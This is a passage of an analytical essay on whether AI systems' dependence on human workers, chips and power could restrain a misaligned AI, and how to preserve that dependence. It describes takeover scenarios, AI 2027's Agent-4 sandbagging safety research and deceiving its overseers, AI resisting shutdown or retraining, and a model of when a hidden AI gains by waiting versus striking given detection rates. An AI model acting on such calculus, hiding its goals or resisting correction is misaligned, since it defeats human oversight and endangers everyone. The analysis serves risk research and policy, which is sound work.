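The AI headquarters Karnofsky describes would depend on people for a long time. Hundreds of millions of AIs could design weapons and trade shares, but people would still have to deliver diesel, replace transformers and assemble the first robots. So his argument is good evidence that AIs could make many plans at once, but weaker evidence that they could carry them out. However, his argument only requires the AIs to find enough allies, not to be self-sufficient, and the evidence on hiring and deception suggests that finding a few thousand would not be hard.

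### One country first

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, puts the steps in a different order. It assumes that vastly superhuman intelligence and molecular manufacturing are both impossible:

1. An AI takes over one country while people appear to stay in charge. It might do this as the secret adviser to a dictator or a winning candidate, or through a staged coup.
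2. It builds robots there, which build more robots, until they can run an economy without people.
3. It attacks everyone else with diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

Taking over one country is easier than taking over the whole world because political systems differ, so a trick that works on a dictator may not work on a parliament. It would also be hard to make several takeovers coincide. The post also notes that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, and would need robots only to rule a world without people.

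The second step is the hardest to believe. The post suggests that it might take around a year, mostly because of chip fabs, and that the new industry would have to grow secretly to a size comparable with the world economy. On Binder's figures, a fully automated industry would double every 9 to 14 months if nobody consumed any of its output. It would need 18 to 28 months to match the world's current industry if it started at a quarter of that size, and five to eight years if it started at a hundredth. These estimates exclude the time needed to automate everything first.

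An industry of that size could not stay hidden, but it might not have to. China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and other countries treat this as competition rather than preparation for an attack. An AI ruling through a popular government could present its factories the same way.

The AI might also take over robots that other people had bought. RAND has warned that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. Such robots could guard workers well before they could do the workers' jobs, which would weaken the workers' position while the AI still needed their labour.

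### Could the workers refuse?

Workers have stopped a seizure of power before. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. The elected government fled, and its supporters called a general strike. Trains, gas and electricity stopped, many officials ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days.

Refusing to work for a regime doesn't always bring it down. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, huge numbers of doctors, railway staff and civil servants went on strike, but the generals were still in power four years later. Their army mostly stayed loyal, and they had sources of income that the strikers could not cut off. An AI that ruled through a loyal army would be in a similar position, except that it would also need its power stations to run without interruption.

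Governments can also replace strikers. When more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers refused to return to work in 1981, President Reagan dismissed them. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff kept many of the planes flying, though rebuilding the workforce took years. An AI able to coach newcomers through an unfamiliar job could recover faster.

The AI would also have a very large pool of people to recruit from. Even if it needed ten million workers, that would be about 0.3% of the world's workers, so it could manage even if almost everyone refused, as long as the few who were willing had the right skills or could learn them in time. To succeed, a strike would therefore have to include nearly everybody who could do certain essential jobs. This is more plausible for the technicians who service EUV machines than for people who clean filters.

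Sabotage takes fewer people. In January 2019 a substandard batch of one chemical ruined so many wafers at a TSMC fab that the company expected to lose about $550 million in sales that quarter. That was an accident, but a few angry workers could do something similar on purpose. This would mostly disrupt the supply of new chips, though, and an AI could survive without those for years. Saboteurs who wanted to stop it quickly would have to attack its power or cooling.

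Workers who cut off an AI's power might also cut off services they needed. By then AI might be running water systems, hospitals, payments and food deliveries, and anyone who switched it off would have to do without these or run them by hand. RAND's robot insurgency exercise used a scenario of this kind, in which the AI controlled robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. The players thought a successful response would depend on preparations made before the crisis. According to RAND, their priorities included more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan.

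Each side could therefore do the other great harm. An AI without electricity would stop within days at most, while people can live for weeks on stored food if they have water. But the AI could recover from a power cut that killed hospital patients, because its files would survive on disk and a single ally with a working generator could restart a copy. The AI could also supply power only to towns whose people kept working. To hold out, people would need pumps, clinics and payment systems that worked without AI, and staff who knew how to run them.

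## Would the dependence last long enough to restrain an AI?

A standoff between workers and an AI that needed them would not last forever, because the AI could use the time to build robots. While it still needed people, it could cooperate with them, wait until it could do without them, or try to seize power early.

### Cooperate, wait or act early

A simple model shows how the choice between waiting and acting early depends on the risk of discovery. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *p*₀ be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, and *p*₁ its chance after *T* years, when robots can do the work. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which people discover such an AI and shut it down. The chance of lasting *T* years is e^(−*hT*), so waiting is the better choice if

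e^(−*hT*) × *p*₁ > *p*₀

Suppose that *p*₀ is 0.2, *p*₁ is 0.9 and *T* is three years:

| *h* | Chance of discovery within a year | Chance of success if the AI waits | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.67 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.37 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.20 | About equal |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.15 | Act now |
| 1.0 | 63% | 0.04 | Act now |

Better detection helps a great deal at first. With no detection, the AI waits and succeeds nine times in ten, but at *h* = 0.5 it succeeds one time in five. Detection beyond that point doesn't help, because the AI acts at once instead of waiting and has the same one-in-five chance. To reduce the danger further, people would have to lower *p*₀, for example by making sure they could always cut the power.

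People would still be better off facing an AI that acted early, since it would probably fail and its failure would warn everyone. (A failed attempt could kill a lot of people, which the model doesn't include.) The more an AI depends on people, the lower *p*₀ is compared with *p*₁, and the more reason it has to wait. So dependence could make an AI behave well for years, and people might take this as evidence that it shared their goals.

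The length of the dependence matters because every extra year is another chance of discovery. With the same chances of success, this is how good detection has to be before waiting stops paying:

| Years the AI must wait | Yearly chance of discovery at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 3% |

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. If Lee is right, even poor detection would probably catch a misaligned AI while it waited to become self-sufficient, but detection would have to be very good if an AI could secure its position in a year.

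An AI that waits also risks being replaced by a newer model. Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that software companies routinely retire old versions of their products. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, about 20 months after releasing it. A model retired that soon could not wait three years unless its successor shared its goals.

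The model can also include cooperation, with a value *c* on a scale where a successful takeover is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. If *c* is 0.3, an AI facing *h* = 0.6 would do better to cooperate than to act now, while an AI facing *h* = 0.3 would still prefer to wait. Good detection therefore lets people offer an AI less and still make cooperation its best option. *c* depends on what the AI wants. One that wanted a modest amount of computing power for a harmless project might find a deal almost as good as taking over.

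But an AI can accept a deal while it waits for its robots to be ready. Once they were, it would compare 0.3 with 0.9, and the deal that had kept the peace for three years would no longer be good enough.

### AI 2027's patient AI

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes in detail an AI that waits. By September 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing AI research and gain influence, with almost no concern for people. It doesn't try to escape its data centre, because as long as it seems trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design its own successor.

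OpenBrain's researchers find signs of trouble. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to the model, as though it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. This evidence isn't proof, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

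The vote shows that discovery restrains an AI only if people then shut it down. If people discovered misaligned AIs at a rate of 0.6 a year but acted on only half of the discoveries, *h* would be 0.3, and waiting would again be the better choice. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) mentions another ending to AI 2027, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

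In the ending of "AI 2027" where the race continues, Agent-4 deals with the threat of being replaced by designing its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By December 2027, Agent-5 is advising senior officials and could plausibly attempt a coup, but it decides against this because people could probably still "pull the plug".

In the AI 2027 scenario, the United States and China fear each other's weapons and set up special economic zones with few regulations in 2028. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, which governments believe will serve both countries. It waits longer than it needs to, because more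 power makes success more certain. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. They stayed alive for another two and a half years and spent that time building the machines that replaced them. The AI still needed their labour for part of this period, so its dependence delayed their deaths but didn't keep them in charge.

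The robot build-up is hard to believe on that schedule. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, or 240 times the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship in 2026. That comparison is a little unfair because the scenario includes other kinds of robot, but 12 million is also about 20 times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. The scenario relies on superintelligent managers converting existing factories, as governments did in the Second World War.

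Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, though he still thought 2027 the most likely year. A slower build-up of robots would give people more time to notice what was happening, but the AI's strategy would still work if they kept ignoring the warning signs.

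Competition could make waiting riskier. In the newer AI Futures Project scenario, two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. If an AI waited for years in that world, a rival's AI with different goals might overtake it. That risk could lead it to act early, or to make a deal with the other AIs, as the American and Chinese systems do in AI 2027.

### Bargaining while power shifts

War between an AI and people would destroy things that both sides want, which gives them a reason to make a deal instead. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) examines why they might fight anyway. It uses the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed to explain wars between countries.

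Suppose the resources at stake are worth 1, the AI has a chance *p* of winning a war, and war would destroy a share *d* of the resources. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to people. These add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than 1, so some peaceful division would always leave both sides better off than fighting. If *p* and *d* are both 0.2, fighting is worth 0.16 to the AI and 0.64 to people, and both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 16% and 36% of the resources.

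Dependence makes peace easier in this model. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would destroy much of what it wanted by fighting them, so *d* would be large and many deals would be acceptable. As robots replaced the workers, *d* would fall and *p* would rise.

Goldstein thinks three causes of war would be unusually strong between people and AI: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of obvious limits on the fighting. If the AI put its chance of winning at 70% and people put theirs at 80%, with *d* still at 0.2, the AI would insist on at least 0.56 and people on at least 0.64, which is together more than there is to share. He expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and many people may refuse to see an AI as something they must bargain with.

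A shift in power could cause a war even if both sides agreed about the odds. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.2 today but will be 0.9 in three years. An AI that accepted 30% today would later demand at least 72%, because it could expect that much from fighting. People who foresaw this would expect to keep at most 28% if they waited, but 64% if they fought now. That would give them a reason to attack first, and the AI might foresee this and attack even earlier. This calculation ignores what each side enjoys during the three years of peace. Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a country acting before a rival could grow stronger.

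Some deals between people and an AI would themselves shift the balance of power. In Goldstein's examples, an AI would become weaker by agreeing to an off switch and stronger by getting permission to improve itself. Robots would raise the same problem, because if people let an AI staff its own power stations with robots in return for peace, they would have much less to bargain with next time.

A war between people and an AI could be worse once it began if it lacked the obvious limits that Goldstein calls focal points. Countries at war often respect a border or spare civilians because each side expects the other to do the same. Goldstein notes that an AI might have no territory, cities or civilians, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return.

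His remedies include better tests of AI abilities, more trade between people and AI, and limits on how fast AI improves. Limiting the speed of improvement deals most directly with the shift in power. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a recognised border and something to lose. That could help them keep a war limited, but it would also give an AI a place to build an industry that didn't need people.

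### Peace through trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein argue that trade could keep the peace even if an AI's goals conflicted with people's. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI misaligned will want to retrain it or shut it down, and the AI will want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

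Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract in which people and AI promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading computing power for a cancer treatment. Each deal would benefit both sides, and over time both would have too much future trade to lose by fighting. Salib and Goldstein think a simple right not to be shut down would work less well, since it benefits the AI only by making people worse off and people could not credibly promise to respect it forever.

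The argument applies to what its proponents call moderate-power AI, which is strong enough to threaten people but would run a serious risk by fighting them. They accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from people and have little to fear from them. This is the main weakness of trade as a long-term protection, because the AI in the timing model starts with moderate power and then grows beyond that level.

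If people and the AI both know when it will stop needing them, cooperation could weaken long before then. If both sides knew that the AI would attack in ten years, people would have a reason to attack in the ninth year, the AI would have a reason to attack in the eighth, and so on back to the present. Cooperation would be easier if neither side knew when the dependence would end, or whether it would.

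Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than most readers would guess. Suppose an AI could do either 100 units of research or 10 units of inspection in an hour, while a person could do one unit of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each unit of inspection it does. It would gain by paying a person less than the value of that research to do the inspection instead.

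An AI would have this reason to leave work to people only while its own time was scarce. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, responds to a version of the argument in which a limit on chips keeps every AI busy and so leaves work for people. It objects that people's work might also be worse, citing patients who would prefer an AI surgeon. An AI running a fab might likewise prefer not to use human technicians if one mistake could ruin thousands of wafers. As chips and robots multiplied, paying people could also come to cost more than replacing them.

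Comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than leaving the other side alone. An AI strong enough to take people's land and energy might gain even more by doing so. The right to own property could help an AI reach that point sooner, because it could legally buy robots and power stations.

*The Silicon Leash*, an essay by the blogger dnhkng, makes a more practical case for cooperation. It estimates that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years. Samsung buys the same ASML machines as TSMC, but according to the essay, only about 50% of the chips from Samsung's 3-nanometre process worked in 2025, compared with more than 90% of TSMC's. dnhkng attributes the gap to tacit knowledge, which an AI would lose if it took over by force and the engineers stopped cooperating.

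If those figures are right, they are good evidence that a rival has trouble copying this knowledge from outside. An AI already working inside TSMC would be in a much better position, because the engineers would see teaching it as part of their job. The estimate of 10 to 20 years is the blogger's own judgement and doesn't follow from the comparison with Samsung.

### Why people might end the dependence themselves

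An AI might not have to do much to end its dependence on people, since companies could make money by ending it. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay automation inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. The industry is lightly regulated, sells little directly to the public and likes new technology. AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can. She says an AI company could take over a supplier's part of the business if the supplier was slow to automate.

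In the debate with Lee, Clara Collier asked about the thousands of minor parts and materials needed to make a chip, where automating any single step brings little reward. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of them. She compares this with software, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text.

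Lee thinks the cheapest factory will usually combine simple machines with a few people. He and Cotra discuss a fixed robot that does 90% of a job as long as somebody puts a box of parts next to it. A humanoid could fetch the box, but it costs more and breaks more often.

The arithmetic supports Lee's view while robots are expensive. Suppose a factory employs 1,000 people at $40,000 a year each. Automating 99% of the work saves $39.6 million a year. Replacing the last ten people saves only another $400,000 a year, so it is worthwhile only if robots that can do all their odd jobs cost less than that per year, including repairs. An AI that wanted to survive without people would care more about automating those last ten jobs than the other 990. Companies don't have that reason to automate them, and might stop at 99% for decades. But if Cotra is right about general-purpose robots, somebody will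 develop them for bigger markets, and the factory will be able to buy ten cheaply.

Countries have reasons of their own to automate. Binder argues that military power rests on industrial capacity, and that in an economy doubling every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. He expects bans on robots to fail because automated industry could be built almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if the two agreed to a ban, every other country would be strongly tempted to go ahead.

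Binder's argument is stronger for robots in general than for the AI production stack. Anyone with money can build an automated furniture factory, but only one company sells new EUV machines and only a few can make the most advanced chips. A small group of governments could therefore decide how much of the work of making these machines and chips stayed with people, at least until another country built its own industry.

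Automation could also weaken the people who might object to it. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and fight wars, and Binder thinks this has given governments a reason to listen to them. A state with automated factories and weapons would lose much of that reason. He compares such a state to those that live on oil money, which can ignore their people and often do. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. If Binder is right, any laws to keep people necessary would have to come early, while voters still had the power to get them passed.

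### How many people an AI needs

Cotra wants a map of the AI production stack that would record what people and machines do at each step. She guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people. The largest single employers, TSMC and ASML, have only about 135,000 employees between them. Most of the rest would have to work in power, mining, chemicals, construction and transport.

Any such count depends heavily on whether it includes all the workers who serve everyone, or only a share of them. AI uses something like 1% of the world's electricity, and counting 1% of the power industry's workers gives a number a hundred times smaller than counting all of them. An AI might need neither number in an emergency, when it could cut off most customers and keep a few power stations for itself. Cotra's guess is for the present industry, and the minimum could be much lower.

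The number of people an AI would need matters because small groups are far easier to recruit. Hiring a thousand people at $40,000 each would cost $40 million a year, which a successful criminal or trader could afford, while hiring ten million would cost $400 billion. To find a thousand willing people, an AI would have to win over only one in 3.5 million workers worldwide.

Lee doesn't expect the number to get that low for a long time. He thinks an AI might be able to run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would need tens of millions of those people. He also hopes that people wouldn't put up with it.

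The total number of workers could be a misleading warning sign. Binder expects that more people might work in factories early in a robot boom, so the total could rise even as people became easier to replace. A large total could also hide a few thousand specialists whom nobody could replace quickly. They would have more power to stop an AI than millions of general labourers, but the AI would also need to win over far fewer people. A useful map would therefore have to show both the size of each group and how long it would take to replace.

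Even a good map of AI's dependence on people might not show when that dependence ended. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, and nobody is sure whether the remaining workers are essential. She also suggests watching for an AI trying to become more self-sufficient. That would help against secret attempts, but in AI 2027 the AI builds its robots in public, with government support.

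### Ways to preserve the dependence

The most direct approach would be to reserve some of the work for people. The reader of Lee's newsletter who proposed banning humanoid robots wanted this. Cotra mentions that people might keep control of power stations, but doesn't recommend it.

The cost would depend on how much work the rule covered. Employing 100,000 people in essential jobs at $100,000 a year each would cost $10 billion, about 1.5% of the $656 billion that dnhkng gives for worldwide chip sales in 2024. Banning all general-purpose robots would cost far more. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present physical output, which full automation could supply within a decade or so. A country that held back alone would also fall behind quickly. If a rival's industry doubled every year, it would be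 32 times its starting size after five years.

An inexpensive rule might not preserve much dependence, though. If the law required a technician to stand beside a machine that could run without one, an AI that had seized power could ignore the law and keep running the machine without the technician. It would depend on the technician only if no available robot could do the job. Expiring chip licences would have an advantage over such a rule because robots couldn't renew them.

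Governments would also have to choose which jobs to protect. If people stopped running power and cooling, an AI would have trouble running within days, but many solar farms and hydroelectric stations already operate with nobody on site. Work inside advanced chip factories is much harder to automate, but an AI could keep running for years without new chips.

Monitoring robot production would cost less than banning robots. Cotra and Lee both want to track how many humanoids companies make, but to test their forecasts rather than to regulate companies. A government could go further and require manufacturers to register each general-purpose robot and report what it can do. China would have to take part, since Chinese companies made over 90% of the humanoids produced in 2025. Manufacturers would have to reveal commercial secrets, and armies would probably want exemptions.

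A register would warn people but wouldn't stop anything by itself, and the warning could come too late if robots improved suddenly. If Cotra is right that bad software mainly holds robots back, a single update could make millions of registered robots capable of replacing technicians. In that case, governments would have to set limits based on what the robots' bodies could do, long before the robots were useful enough to look dangerous.

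Limiting fully automated fabs would involve far fewer companies. The closest existing plan is MIRI's draft agreement, which would control how many AI chips are made and where they go. Governments could add a rule about how many essential steps in a fab must depend on people, though the draft doesn't include one.

If trained workers were already scarce, as they were when TSMC moved into Arizona, such a rule would delay new fabs and make chips more expensive. Chipmakers would also lose any quality gains they could get from taking people out of the process. People worried about AI might welcome fewer chips, but every other industry that uses advanced chips would also face the higher prices and reduced supply.

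All of these measures would lengthen *T*, the time an AI has to wait, giving people more chances to discover it. They would do less to restrain an AI that could take power while it still needed human workers. They could also prompt an earlier attack. If an AI learned that a new law would keep it dependent for another 20 years, it might act before the law took effect, so people would need to be confident that they could defeat an early attempt before announcing such a law.
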